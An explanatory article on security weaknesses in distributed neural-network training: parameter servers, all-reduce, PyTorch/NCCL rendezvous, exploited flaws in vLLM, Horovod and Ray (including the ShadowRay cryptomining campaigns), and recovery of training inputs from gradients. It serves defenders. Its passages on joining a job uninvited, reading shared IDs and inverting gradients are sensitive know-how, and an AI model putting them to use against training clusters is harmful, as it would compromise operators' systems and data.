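# Security of parameter servers and all-reduce communication in distributed deep-learning training

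## How do training workers combine their gradients, and whom do they have to trust?

Distributed deep-learning training spreads the training of one neural network across many machines, because the largest networks need far more memory and speed than one machine has. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 reportedly took more than 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train, according to *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial by Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) on the network traffic of such jobs. The machines combine their results after every small step of training. They either send them to a central machine, called the parameter server, or use an operation called all-reduce, which needs no central machine and leaves every machine with the same total.

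The synchronisation layer is the software and network links that the machines use to find each other and combine results. Its output goes into every copy of the model, so one false contribution can affect all of them. The messages also carry information about the model and its training data.

### One step of data-parallel training

A neural network turns input into output using adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training changes the parameters a little at a time so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. Each change is based on the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error.

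In data-parallel training, every worker holds a copy of the model. A worker is a process, usually tied to one accelerator such as a GPU, and its number within the job is its rank. At each step, worker *i* takes its own small batch of examples, runs them through its copy and computes a gradient g_i. The workers average their gradients, and the parameters change by the rule

w_new = w − η · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n) / n

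where w is the list of d parameters, n is the number of workers and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Only the sum in this formula requires communication. Each worker can do the rest alone.

If all workers start from the same parameters and apply the same average gradient, their copies stay identical, and nobody has to resend the parameters. PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017), the manual page (revised in June 2026) for the communication functions of a widely used training library, lists this as an advantage of the method. Whether the copies agree therefore depends entirely on every worker receiving the same, correct average.

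Large jobs usually split the model itself as well. In pipeline parallelism, successive groups of layers sit on different machines and pass intermediate values along; in tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the arithmetic inside each layer. Avesani and colleagues give the example of a small GPT-2-type model, where data parallelism requires one 256 MB exchange after two batches, while tensor parallelism requires several 50 MB exchanges in every layer. *SENTINEL* (2026), a study of pipeline training across loosely connected machines, shows that malicious workers can also corrupt the values passed between pipeline stages. Most such systems still average gradients between machines that hold the same part of the model, and the same security questions apply to that average.

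### The parameter server

A parameter server stores the model parameters. In each round, the workers push their gradients to the server, the server combines them and updates the parameters, and the workers pull the new values before they compute again. Suppose three workers hold the gradients (1,2,3), (4,5,6) and (7,8,9). The server adds them to get (12,15,18), divides by three to get the average, (4,5,6), and subtracts the average times the learning rate η from the parameters.

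In synchronous training, which *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021) describes formally, the server waits for every worker before it changes the model. An asynchronous server applies each contribution as it arrives, so a slow machine does not hold up the others, but some gradients are computed from slightly old parameters. A push is usually cumulative, meaning that the server adds the term the worker sends to the stored value. In the classic design, as *Dynamic Parameter Allocation in Parameter Servers* (2020) describes, exactly one server holds the current value of each parameter. Every read and write of that parameter goes through that server, so a worker has no second copy to check the answer against.

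The design's practical weakness is the load on the server. At each step the server receives n gradients of d numbers and sends out n copies of d parameters, a total of 2 × n × d numbers, while each worker handles only 2 × d. For a model with one billion parameters, two bytes per number and 64 workers, each gradient is 2 GB, so the server has to receive 128 GB and send 128 GB at every step. Compression reduces this load, as does dividing the parameters among several servers, each responsible for one range.

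If that division produces as many ranges as there are workers, and each worker also serves one range, servers and workers are no longer distinct. The pattern of messages is then the same as in all-reduce, as *Distributed Learning Systems with First-order Methods* (2021) shows. In security terms, all-reduce replaces the central server by giving every worker a small part of the server's job and power.

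### Ring all-reduce

In the simplest all-reduce, every worker sends its whole gradient to every other worker. Each sends (n−1)d numbers, which is 126 GB in the example above. Ring all-reduce reduces this traffic by arranging the workers in a logical circle and cutting each worker's gradient into n chunks. In the first phase, reduce-scatter, workers pass partial sums round the circle until each holds the complete sum of one chunk. In the second phase, all-gather, they pass the finished chunks round until every worker has all of them.

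Let workers A, B and C hold (1,2,3), (4,5,6) and (7,8,9), with A sending to B, B to C and C to A. Each chunk is a single number.

| Moment | Messages | A holds | B holds | C holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | (7, 8, 9) |
| Reduce-scatter, step 1 | A sends 1, B sends 5, C sends 9 | (1, 2, 12) | (5, 5, 6) | (7, 13, 9) |
| Reduce-scatter, step 2 | A sends 12, B sends 5, C sends 13 | (1, 15, 12) | (5, 5, 18) | (12, 13, 9) |
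| All-gather, step 1 | A sends 15, B sends 18, C sends 12 | (12, 15, 12) | (5, 15, 18) | (12, 13, 18) |
| All-gather, step 2 | A sends 12, B sends 15, C sends 18 | (12, 15, 18) | (12, 15, 18) | (12, 15, 18) |

During reduce-scatter, the receiver adds the incoming number to its own. After two steps, C has the complete first sum (7+4+1 = 12), A the second (15) and B the third (18). During all-gather, the receiver instead replaces its own number with the incoming one. Dividing the sums by three gives the average, (4,5,6), the same result as with the parameter server.

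The traffic follows from counting. Each phase has n−1 steps, and in each step a worker sends one chunk of d/n numbers. A worker therefore sends

2 · (n−1) · d/n = 2(n−1)d/n

numbers in all. For three workers and three parameters that is four numbers, as in the table. As n grows the figure approaches 2d and never exceeds it. With 64 workers and a gradient of 2 GB, each worker sends about 3.9 GB.

Any all-reduce built from these two phases requires every worker to send and receive at least (n−1)d/n numbers in each phase, according to *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications* (2022). The ring meets this lower bound exactly. *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020), a survey, credits Patarasuk and colleagues with proving in 2009 that the ring makes optimal use of bandwidth.

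The ring is also slow because its 2(n−1) steps must happen one after another. With 1,024 workers, it takes 2,046 steps. In a balanced tree, sums move up from the leaves to a root and the result moves back down, which takes the same workers about 20 steps. The total traffic is the same. Trees therefore suit short messages, where the fixed delay of each step takes up most of the time, while rings suit long messages such as gradients.

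A collective library carries out such operations. On NVIDIA's GPUs this is normally NCCL, the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces its inner workings through its source code. In a ring of k GPUs, each GPU first sends a chunk of its numbers to the next GPU. For the next k−2 steps, it receives a chunk, adds its own numbers and passes the result on. It then receives another chunk, adds the last contribution, stores the finished chunk and forwards it. For another k−2 steps, it receives finished chunks, stores them and forwards them unchanged. In the last step, it only receives a chunk.

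This sequence requires workers to trust the totals they receive. In the example, C receives 5 from B in the second step but cannot check that it is 1+4, because C never sees the 1. Every worker normally alters totals on behalf of others, so a dishonest worker can alter them incorrectly.

The ring hides a good deal from each worker. B receives one raw chunk of A's gradient (the number 1) and after that only sums. In a ring of any length, this protection fails if a worker's two neighbours pool their data. A has every partial sum it sent to B, and C has every sum B sent on, so together they can subtract one from the other and recover B's entire gradient.

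### Butterfly all-reduce

In butterfly all-reduce, each peer aggregates one slice of the vector. The peers cut their gradients into n slices, as before, and send every first slice directly to peer 1, every second slice to peer 2, and so on. In the example, A would receive 4 and 7, add its own 1, and return 12 to the others. B would compute 15 and C would compute 18. Each peer sends n−1 slices in the first phase and n−1 copies of its result in the second, so it again sends 2(n−1)d/n numbers in total.

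A butterfly requires the same amount of communication as a ring, but each aggregator sees the raw slice from every participant. This is worse for confidentiality but better for integrity, since a peer that sees all the contributions can replace plain averaging with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. If a slice comes out wrong, only one peer can have computed it. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) uses the butterfly in its protocol for mutually distrustful volunteers, partly because aggregating non-overlapping parts helps to identify an attacker. The paper also cites a finding that the butterfly is close to optimal over slow connections such as the Internet.

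### Where each architecture is in use

Parameter servers came first in large-scale deep learning. DistBelief (2012) used them to train across uneven hardware and unreliable networks. Collective operations took over as uniform GPU clusters with fast links became common. *Revisiting Parameter Server in LLM Post-Training* (Wan, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the mainstream approach for data-parallel training. Many large jobs use the two halves of all-reduce separately. In fully sharded training, each device permanently stores only a fraction of the parameters. An all-gather assembles each layer's parameters just before use, and a reduce-scatter afterwards gives each device the summed gradient for its fraction.

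Parameter servers suit models in which each batch uses only a few of the parameters. *Distributed Collaborative Hashing and Its Applications in Ant Financial* (2018) describes a recommendation system of this type. Its workers first check which parameters the next batch will need and pull only those.

The parameter-server idea is also returning in language-model training. All-reduce makes every device wait for the slowest. In post-training, the stage that adapts an already trained language model, texts vary so much in length that devices can stand idle for up to half the time. Wan and colleagues let each device fetch parameters from its peers and push gradients to them whenever it is ready, so each device acts as both a worker and a small parameter server. On up to 32 GPUs, this ran as much as 36% faster than the standard method. The transfers use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which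 lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. The machine that owns the memory takes no active part in most of these transfers, which makes them faster but gives its software no natural point at which to inspect a request.

### How a job starts

All-reduce needs no server during training, but the workers first need a meeting point where they can find each other, receive ranks and exchange addresses. This step is called the rendezvous.

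The usual launcher in PyTorch is torchrun. The operator runs it on each machine, passing it the number of machines, the number of processes per machine, a job identifier and the address of the machine that hosts the rendezvous. The rendezvous port defaults to 29400. torchrun starts the worker processes, assigns their ranks and gives each one its settings in environment variables. These include the host name of the machine with rank 0 and a port on which that machine can run a key-value store, a small shared database where any worker can write entries for others to read.

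The rendezvous gives each process access to the store, its own rank, and the total number of processes. The initialisation call then blocks until all processes have joined. Next, the collective library sets up its own connections. In NCCL, one process creates a unique object that the others need to join the same group, as NVIDIA's *Creating a Communicator* explains. Each of the n GPUs joins with a rank between 0 and n−1, and the library lays out its rings and trees.

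It also chooses how the data travels. Inside a machine, data moves over NVLink (NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs), PCIe or shared memory. Between machines, it moves by RDMA over InfiniBand or suitable Ethernet, or over TCP if RDMA isn't available. With RDMA, the receiver announces the address of a memory buffer and the key that permits access to it, and the sender's network card writes directly to that buffer.

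To join the group, a worker therefore needs to know where the store is and what it contains. PyTorch's *Security Policy* restricts these functions to internal networks because they neither authorise connections nor encrypt messages.

The start-up design also affects what happens when a worker fails. If one stops responding during an all-reduce, the others wait until a timeout expires, and then their processes abort. The default timeout is ten minutes with NCCL and thirty minutes with other libraries. The launcher then restarts all workers, including the healthy ones.

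### Three settings

Who might attack depends on who owns the machines. In a cluster with one owner, that owner controls the hardware, the network, the code and every worker. In a rented or shared cloud, the model's owner runs its software on a provider's machines, often alongside other customers. In an open run, volunteers or separate research groups contribute their own computers over the Internet, and no party controls them all.

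NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by whether the attacker aims to break availability, integrity or privacy, and notes that conventional computer security calls privacy "confidentiality". At the synchronisation layer, confidentiality means that nobody reads gradients, parameters or training data without permission. Integrity means that each update is the agreed combination of correctly computed gradients. Availability means that steps finish on time.

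Confidentiality, integrity and availability require different protection. Encrypting a link stops someone who taps the cable from reading the traffic, but a worker with a valid key can still send a false gradient through it. Even when every worker is honest, the averaged gradient can reveal training data, and a run with honest workers and no leaks still stops if someone cuts the network.

### Six positions for an attacker

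The table below assumes that both architectures use simple averaging, with no encryption and no checks on who connects. "All-reduce" means ring all-reduce unless the entry mentions the butterfly.

| Attacker's position | Under a parameter server | Under all-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the network, who can tap or change traffic on a link but has no account on the machines | Reads one worker's gradient and the model; at the server's own link, every worker's gradient. Alters the same messages. Stops the run by cutting off the server. | Reads one raw chunk of the sender's gradient, partial sums and nearly all of the final sum. Alters any chunk on that link. Stops the run by cutting any link of the ring. |
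| Co-tenant, another customer on the same cloud | Reads and alters nothing while the provider's isolation holds. Slows the run by crowding the server's links. | Reads and alters nothing while isolation holds. Slows everybody by crowding the links of any one worker. |
| Compromised worker | Reads the model and, from its changes, the combined update, but no other worker's gradient. Alters only its own gradient. Stalls a synchronous run by staying silent; an asynchronous run continues. | Reads the model, the sum and a chunk of one neighbour's gradient; in a butterfly, a slice of everyone's. Alters its own gradient and also the sums that it forwards or computes. Stalls the run by staying silent. |
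| Dishonest server or relay | Reads every gradient and the whole model. Alters the model at will, and can send different versions to different workers. Stops the run. | No central server exists. A network switch that adds up gradients reads, alters or drops what passes through it. The host of the rendezvous store can misdirect workers at the start. |
| Host operator, who controls the operating system beneath the job | On the server's machine, has all the powers of a dishonest server. On a worker's machine, reads that worker's data and model, alters its gradient and can switch it off. | Has the powers of a compromised worker on each machine that it runs, and reads the training data there. With all the machines, reads, alters and stops everything. |
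| Insider who can change the code | Reads, alters and stops everything that the changed program handles. A change to the server's code is enough to control the model. | Reads, alters and stops everything. All workers normally run the same program, so one change reaches them all. |

Some network switches already in use help compute the sum of the gradients as well as carrying messages. Hu and colleagues note that NCCL can use NVIDIA's SHARP feature to hand part of the addition to switches, to reduce traffic and delay.

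The choice of architecture matters most when a worker is compromised or the server is dishonest. With a parameter server, a compromised worker can corrupt only its own gradient, but everything else depends on one machine. All-reduce removes that machine but lets each worker alter more than its own gradient. Research on defences has often assumed an honest server. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, for example, consider an attacker who controls several colluding workers and knows the full model and all task assignments, but they state in a footnote that they assume the parameter server is reliable. Such results do not carry over to all-reduce, which has no such server, or to a server run by someone the workers have reason to distrust.

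Doubt about whom to trust is the starting point in federated learning, where participants keep their data private and train a model together through a server. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) considers both a curious server, which can analyse gradients to extract sensitive information about individual data points, and malicious workers, who can significantly degrade the model even in small numbers.

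The architecture makes little difference to the host operator and the insider, the attackers who matter most in a rented cloud. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, assume an attacker who controls all software on the host and can probe its physical connections, and can therefore read or change the traffic between processors and GPUs. The usual defense is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change.

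How much protection a TEE offers depends on what the attacker can do to it. Lee and colleagues do not consider side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing, memory use and similar traces. *ExclaveFL* (2024) assumes an attacker who can use these attacks and who also controls the operating system and all network traffic. It excludes only advanced physical attacks. Against this attacker, it promises to detect, but not to prevent, any departure from the agreed training procedure that influences the final model.

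A TEE also protects whatever program runs inside it, even a malicious one. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) therefore counts the training code among the threats, since its author may have written it to leak private data to storage. An insider in a cluster with one owner poses the same threat. If that cluster's network is closed and its administrators are loyal, outsiders and the host operator are lesser concerns. The remaining dangers are an intruder who has already got in, an employee with the right to change code, and faulty hardware that computes wrong results.

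Anyone may join an open training run, so compromised workers are to be expected. Confidentiality matters less there if the training data are public, as Gorbunov and colleagues assume. They also assume that fewer than half of the peers are malicious, and they divide malicious behavior into four categories. In a gradient attack, a peer sends a false gradient but otherwise behaves normally. In an aggregation attack, it returns a wrong result for the slice it was assigned to combine, while accomplices cover for it. In a reputation attack, it falsely accuses an honest peer of cheating to get that peer expelled. The last category covers every other breach of the protocol, such as refusing to send data before a deadline. Aggregation attacks arise only when the workers combine the gradients themselves, because workers that use an honest parameter server have no slice to falsify.

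## Can a machine that does not belong to a job join it or take it over?

With PyTorch's default settings, an outside machine can join a job or take it over if it can reach the job's ports over the network. The start-up procedure checks whether the workers agree about the job's size and layout, but not who they are. An uninvited machine could join the all-reduce as a worker or use an open port to run its own programs on one of the job's machines. In the best-documented attacks, the intruders ran their own programs, mostly to mine cryptocurrency.

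### What PyTorch checks when a worker joins

In a job with four workers, ranks 0 to 3, each worker starts with four settings: the master address, the master port, its own rank and the world size (the total number of workers). Workers use the address and port to reach the TCPStore, the key-value store that PyTorch normally uses for the rendezvous.

The worker begins by opening a network connection to the store. Recent versions require it to send a fixed number, which anyone can look up in PyTorch's source code. The number turns away programs that connect by mistake. The store requires no password, certificate or other credential. By default, it also listens on every network interface of its host, including any that face the public Internet. According to vLLM's *Security*, a guide to running the vLLM inference software safely, PyTorch's developers intend its distributed functions to be insecure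 by default.

Once connected, the worker can read every entry in the store, add entries and overwrite existing ones. No entry has an owner.

The worker then reports its rank and the world size. PyTorch counts the workers that arrive and waits until there are four. This count shows whether a worker is missing, but not whether one of the four is a machine from outside the job.

On NVIDIA GPUs, the workers next have to form an NCCL group. The process with rank 0 creates a unique ID, as the code walk-through *Initialization and generation of ncclUniqueId* shows, and PyTorch passes it to the other processes through the store. Every process then calls NCCL's initialisation function with that ID, as Hu and colleagues describe. The ID contains the address at which rank 0 is listening and a random 64-bit number. Each worker connects to that address and sends its rank, the number of workers it expects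 and its own address. Rank 0 checks that all workers give the same total and that no two claim the same rank. It then sends each worker the address of its neighbour in a ring, and the workers pass their connection details around the ring.

These checks catch mistakes such as starting the same worker twice, because the duplicate rank stops the job. They also obstruct an outside machine, because all four ranks are already assigned. If the outside machine claims rank 2 and the real rank 2 also tries to join, start-up normally fails. But if the real worker has crashed or cannot reach the store, nothing in the procedure distinguishes the outside machine from it.

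The rank an outside machine takes also affects what it can do. PyTorch's data-parallel module copies the parameters from rank 0 to all other workers at the start, so every worker begins with the same model. An outside machine with rank 2 would therefore receive the whole model before the first training step, while one with rank 0 would supply the parameters from which all the other workers start training.

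*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes NCCLX, Meta's modified version of NCCL. With thousands of workers, connection requests overwhelm the single process that NCCL uses to introduce workers to each other. NCCLX instead lets workers find their peers through the TCPStore. Together with other changes, this made start-up as much as 11 times faster, but finding peers this way also makes workers depend even more on the store's entries being genuine.

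### Why the unique ID is weak proof of identity

A shared cluster may run hundreds of jobs on the same machines and ports. If a worker connects to the wrong job, the two jobs could mix up their data. NCCL prevents this with a "magic" value, a 64-bit number that the connecting side sends and the receiving side compares with its own. A 64-bit number has 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible values. If 1,000 groups each pick one at random, there are 499,500 pairs of groups, and the chance that any pair shares a value is about

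499,500 / (1.8 × 10^19) ≈ 2.7 × 10^−14

or less than one in thirty trillion. As protection against accidents, this is more than enough.

Anyone who connects to the store can read the unique ID, so an attacker does not need to guess it. The ID also crosses the network unencrypted, so anyone who taps the link can read it. All workers in a group use the same ID, so it does not identify which worker is connecting. It stays the same for as long as the group exists.

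In a sound proof of identity, each worker holds its own secret key and uses it to answer a fresh random challenge. The answer shows that the worker has the key without revealing it, and an eavesdropper cannot reuse the answer later. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, can provide this proof for links between workers.

Some of NCCL's connections use a separate magic value, which the operator can set with NCCL_SOCKET_MAGIC. AMD's *Environment Variables*, from the manual for its version of NCCL, describes this setting, and NVIDIA lists it too. If the operator doesn't set a value, every job uses the same built-in number. If the value is invalid, the library prints a warning and uses the built-in number. AMD suggests using the job number assigned by Slurm, a common cluster scheduler, to reduce accidental cross-talk between unrelated jobs. Slurm assigns job numbers in sequence and usually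 lets users see each other's jobs, so anyone with an account on the cluster could work out a value chosen this way.

*NCCL API 使用详解* reproduces NVIDIA's statement that NCCL, like other libraries built for performance, does not provide secure network communication between GPUs.

### What the maintainers promise

PyTorch's developers take the same position. They state in the security policy for version 2.6.0 that PyTorch's distributed functions accept connections from anywhere and run whatever workload they receive without checking it. Anyone with access to the network can therefore run any program with the privileges of the user who started the job.

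Besides adding up gradients, PyTorch's distributed package lets one machine run functions on another through remote procedure calls. Python programs also often exchange data in a format called pickle. A pickle can contain instructions that Python carries out while it rebuilds the data, so anyone who can get a program to load a pickle they wrote can run code on that program's machine.

The developers of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, give almost the same warning about its training server, and that warning was still in place in June 2026. The server has no authorisation by default, sends messages unencrypted and runs the computations it receives without checking them.

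MXNet, an older library that the Apache Software Foundation has retired, uses a parameter server. Apache MXNet's *MXNet Security Best Practices* lists the same gaps and a more unusual one. A worker can send the server a custom optimiser (the program that turns gradients into parameter changes) as a pickle, which the server runs without further checks. A compromised worker can therefore replace the program that combines every worker's gradients, as well as corrupt its own gradient.

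PyTorch and TensorFlow both give performance as the reason for leaving out authorisation and encryption. This reason is stronger for encryption, which requires work on every byte that the workers exchange. A worker needs to prove its identity only when it opens a connection, which takes little time in a run that lasts for weeks. However, these checks would lengthen start-up by adding an exchange of messages to every connection, and *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* found that start-up time already grows faster than the number of GPUs as clusters approach 100,000.

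The maintainers expect users to isolate the network instead. TensorFlow's developers write that isolation is the user's responsibility and that they do not count its absence as a vulnerability. PyTorch's policy also excludes problems of this kind from its definition of a vulnerability. As a result, researchers have reported flaws that nobody intends to fix. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* describes one report of remote code execution in PyTorch, which several parties dispute, saying the behaviour is intended. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws.) In the PyTorch forum thread *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a user upgraded after a security scanner raised an alarm, but the alarm remained. A reply pointed to a similar CVE entry that the catalogue had rejected, perhaps because PyTorch's policy allows these functions only in trusted environments.

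How well isolation works depends on the setting. In a cluster with one owner, the owner can put the training machines on a separate network. On InfiniBand, administrators can divide the network into partitions, and AMD's manual describes how to assign NCCL's traffic to a particular one. In a rented cloud, the customer has to set up a private virtual network and a firewall. Apache MXNet's developers advise allowing only the connections that the cluster's machines require. TensorFlow's developers say that where several customers share a service, isolation also has to stop one customer from running computations under another's identity. In a run open to volunteers, the operator cannot isolate the network from strangers because they are supposed to connect.

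Isolation also fails if an untrusted program is already running inside the network. For example, vLLM can let a language model write Python code and run it in a container, a partly separated environment on the same machine. According to vLLM's guide, the container has no network isolation by default, so the model's code may be able to reach PyTorch's internal ports. An outsider who manipulates the model's input could influence that code.

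### Flaws in vLLM and Horovod

In 2025, vLLM's developers fixed a flaw caused by the TCPStore listening on all network interfaces. vLLM runs models and does not train them, but it uses PyTorch's communication functions when it spreads a model over several machines. One of its features passes cached results between machines, and the operator could specify a private network address for this traffic. According to the CVE Program's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2025), the official entry for CVE-2025-47277, PyTorch used that address only to find the store, which still accepted connections on all interfaces.

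An operator could therefore follow the instructions and still leave the service open to other networks. The service also rebuilt program objects from untrusted data, so anyone who reached it could run code on the machine. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in the entry. It affected only installations of versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 that used this feature with vLLM's older engine. Version 0.8.5 forces the store to use the private interface. When the catalogue published the entry in May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no known exploitation.

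The vLLM developers fixed the problem in their own code and left PyTorch's default unchanged. Other programs that use the TCPStore have to make the same fix or rely on a firewall.

Horovod, a library for data-parallel training with all-reduce, had a flaw in its rendezvous server, which keeps track of workers as they join and leave during training in elastic mode. According to the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in ElasticRendezvousHandler in horovod/horovod* (2025), the entry for CVE-2024-10190, the server loaded incoming values as pickles without first checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach it could run code on it. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.8, lists all versions up to 0.28.1 as affected, and names no corrected version. CISA noted in March 2025 that a demonstration of the attack existed, but it recorded no attacks on real systems.

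### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

Attackers have exploited Ray's lack of authentication for years. Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by Anyscale, that distributes Python programs over a cluster. It starts the workers and assigns them to machines, so whoever controls Ray controls every machine in the cluster, even though Ray doesn't usually add up the gradients itself.

Ray accepts jobs through a web interface, and for most of its history anyone who could reach that interface could submit one. Security researchers reported this in 2023 as CVE-2023-48022. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* reports that Anyscale disputed that this was a flaw because Ray's documentation limited its use to controlled networks. Many users put Ray on the open Internet anyway.

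In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a first wave of attacks, which it named ShadowRay. In November 2025 Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a second wave by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. These attackers searched the Internet for open Ray interfaces and submitted their own jobs. They then used Ray's scheduler to run their software on every machine in the cluster, and searched for further victims from the captured clusters.

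Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the Internet, though elsewhere in the same article they say over 200,000. They confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised, and do not say how large it is. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. SecurityWeek reports that many servers belonging to startups and research organisations were compromised, but Lumelsky and Elbaz write only that many of the *exposed* servers belong to such organisations.

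The size of the first wave is also uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz report thousands of compromised servers, while SecurityWeek reports hundreds of clusters. Both could be true, since one cluster may contain many servers. Oligo sells protection against such attacks and benefits if they look serious, but its article includes logs and screenshots from compromised machines.

The intruders mainly mined cryptocurrency, and they looked for expensive NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Some of their software used only about 60% of a cluster's processors to avoid attention. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity while hidden mining software occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory. Rival groups shut down each other's miners and often the cluster owners' work. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

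The intruders also stole database credentials from the settings of running jobs, and many of the machines held keys to cloud accounts. On one server, they had access to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets. They used captured machines to flood other websites with traffic.

Anyscale added an optional password, which Ray calls a token, to Ray 2.52.0 in November 2025 but left it off by default. OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) lists that default as a critical vulnerability in its own right, CVE-2025-34351. In May 2026, Ray's *Token Authentication* still gave the default as "disabled". According to newer Ray documentation, version 2.59 turns the token on by default for clusters that a program starts on its own machine. A user who starts a cluster by hand without a token gets a warning, and the cluster runs unprotected. Version 2.61 turns the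 token on by default for all clusters, and starting one by hand fails if no token exists.

The token blocks the route that the ShadowRay attackers used, but every machine in the cluster stores the same token in a plain text file, and it never expires. An intruder on one machine can read it and use it from anywhere that can reach the cluster. Ray also sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Anyscale's *Ray security token based authentication* explains that Ray attaches the token to its internal requests automatically. The TCPStore and NCCL connections that PyTorch opens between workers are separate and still require no credential.

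In August 2026, CISA announced that attackers were exploiting another flaw in Ray and gave US federal agencies three days to fix it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-62593. It affects developers who run Ray on their own computers. Ray had a check to block requests from web browsers, but requests from Firefox and Safari could get past it. A malicious web page or advertisement could therefore run code on the developer's computer through Ray, even if outsiders could not connect to Ray directly. The page or advertisement could also attack other Ray installations on the same network. Ray 2.52.0 fixes the flaw.

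### Taking over a host and joining as a worker

In the vLLM, Horovod and Ray cases, the attacker gained control of a host. Joining the collective requires different preparation and gives the attacker different powers.

| | Taking over a host | Joining as a worker |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | One reachable service that runs code for strangers | Access to the store, a rank that nobody else claims, and software that follows the job's communication step by step |
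| What the attacker can read | The model, the training data and any passwords on that machine | The model, the summed gradients and whatever other workers send it |
| What the attacker can alter | The training program, saved copies of the model and that worker's gradients | Its own gradient and the sums that it forwards or computes |
| Likely signs | Unknown programs, high processor use, unusual network traffic | A duplicate rank, a stalled step or an unfamiliar machine among the workers |

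An uninvited worker has to behave almost exactly like a real one, because all workers must call the same collective operations in the same order, with arrays of matching size. If it sends an array of the wrong length or misses a call, the job is likely to crash or hang. The attacker therefore needs to know the model's structure and how the job divides it among the machines. An intruder already on one of those machines can achieve the same end more easily by changing the training program running there.

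The ShadowRay intruders could therefore have altered gradients on any captured machine that was training a model. Lumelsky and Elbaz report no such change, and neither does SecurityWeek. The CVE entries for vLLM and Horovod describe flaws but report no attacks on training. This absence of reports is only weak evidence that no one tampered with training. Investigators found the miners through processor use, network connections and the jobs left in Ray's history. A small change to a gradient need not leave any of these traces, and Lumelsky and Elbaz do not describe checking for one. Mining and theft also bring in money quickly, while it is less obvious how an ordinary criminal would profit from damaging a stranger's model.

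### Why elastic training widens the opening

Ordinary training has a fixed number of workers, but an elastic job can continue after a machine fails or use extra machines when they become free. In PyTorch, the operator sets a minimum and a maximum number of machines. When a machine joins or leaves, the launcher restarts all the workers, as it does after a failure. They receive new ranks and normally continue from the job's last saved state.

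This removes the main obstacle to an uninvited worker, which in the four-worker job had to take another worker's place. If the same job allows up to eight workers, four places are free, and it is normal for a fifth worker to join. The rendezvous also has to stay open for the whole run, which may last months, so an attacker does not have to be present at the start.

Free places also give strangers more influence. If k strangers join n honest workers and the job averages all gradients equally, the strangers supply a fraction

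k / (n + k)

of the average. Four strangers in the eight-worker job would supply half of it. One attacker could run all four, because the rendezvous does not check whether different workers belong to different people.

An outside machine can also disrupt an elastic job without sending any gradients. Each time a machine joins or leaves, the job loses the work done since its last saved state. If a machine joins and leaves often enough, training may make no progress.

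Credentials can help, but they are harder to protect in elastic training because the secret must stay available for machines that join later. In a fixed job, the operator can withdraw the secret once all the workers have connected. In version 2.61 of Ray, the head node, which manages the cluster, automatically copies a secret token to each new machine it launches, and a machine without the token cannot join. But the head node must hold the token for the life of the cluster, and anyone who captures the token can admit more machines.

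In clusters with one owner and in rented clouds, the system that launches the machines can keep a list of those it has started, and the operator can admit only machines on that list. An open run has no such list because volunteers start their own machines. A credential in an open run shows only that the same participant has returned, not that the participant is honest or that two participants are different people.

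## What can someone learn by reading the gradient traffic?

Someone who captures one worker's gradient from a small batch can often recover most of the text that produced it. Recovery becomes harder as the gradient combines more examples. Ring all-reduce mostly sends sums of several workers' gradients, which gives some protection, but someone listening to the links on both sides of a worker can work out that worker's whole gradient. The traffic may also include the model's parameters, which can be worth more to a thief than the training examples.

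### Why a gradient contains its training data

In a linear layer, a basic building block of most networks, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias:

y = W · x + b

Let δ be a list with one number per output, showing how much the error changes when that output changes. The gradients are then

gradient of W = δ · xᵀ  and  gradient of b = δ

Each row of the weight gradient is the input x multiplied by one number from δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's pre-activation outputs. The bias gradient contains that same number, so dividing the row by it gives x exactly, provided the number isn't zero. Suppose a layer with two outputs receives the input (3, 1, 2), and δ is (0.5, −0.2). The first row of the weight gradient is then (1.5, 0.5, 1), and the first entry of the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the row by 0.5 gives (3, 1, 2).

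| Output | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Weight gradient ÷ bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.5 | (3, 1, 2) |
| Second | (−0.6, −0.2, −0.4) | −0.2 | (3, 1, 2) |

The division doesn't even require the model's parameters.

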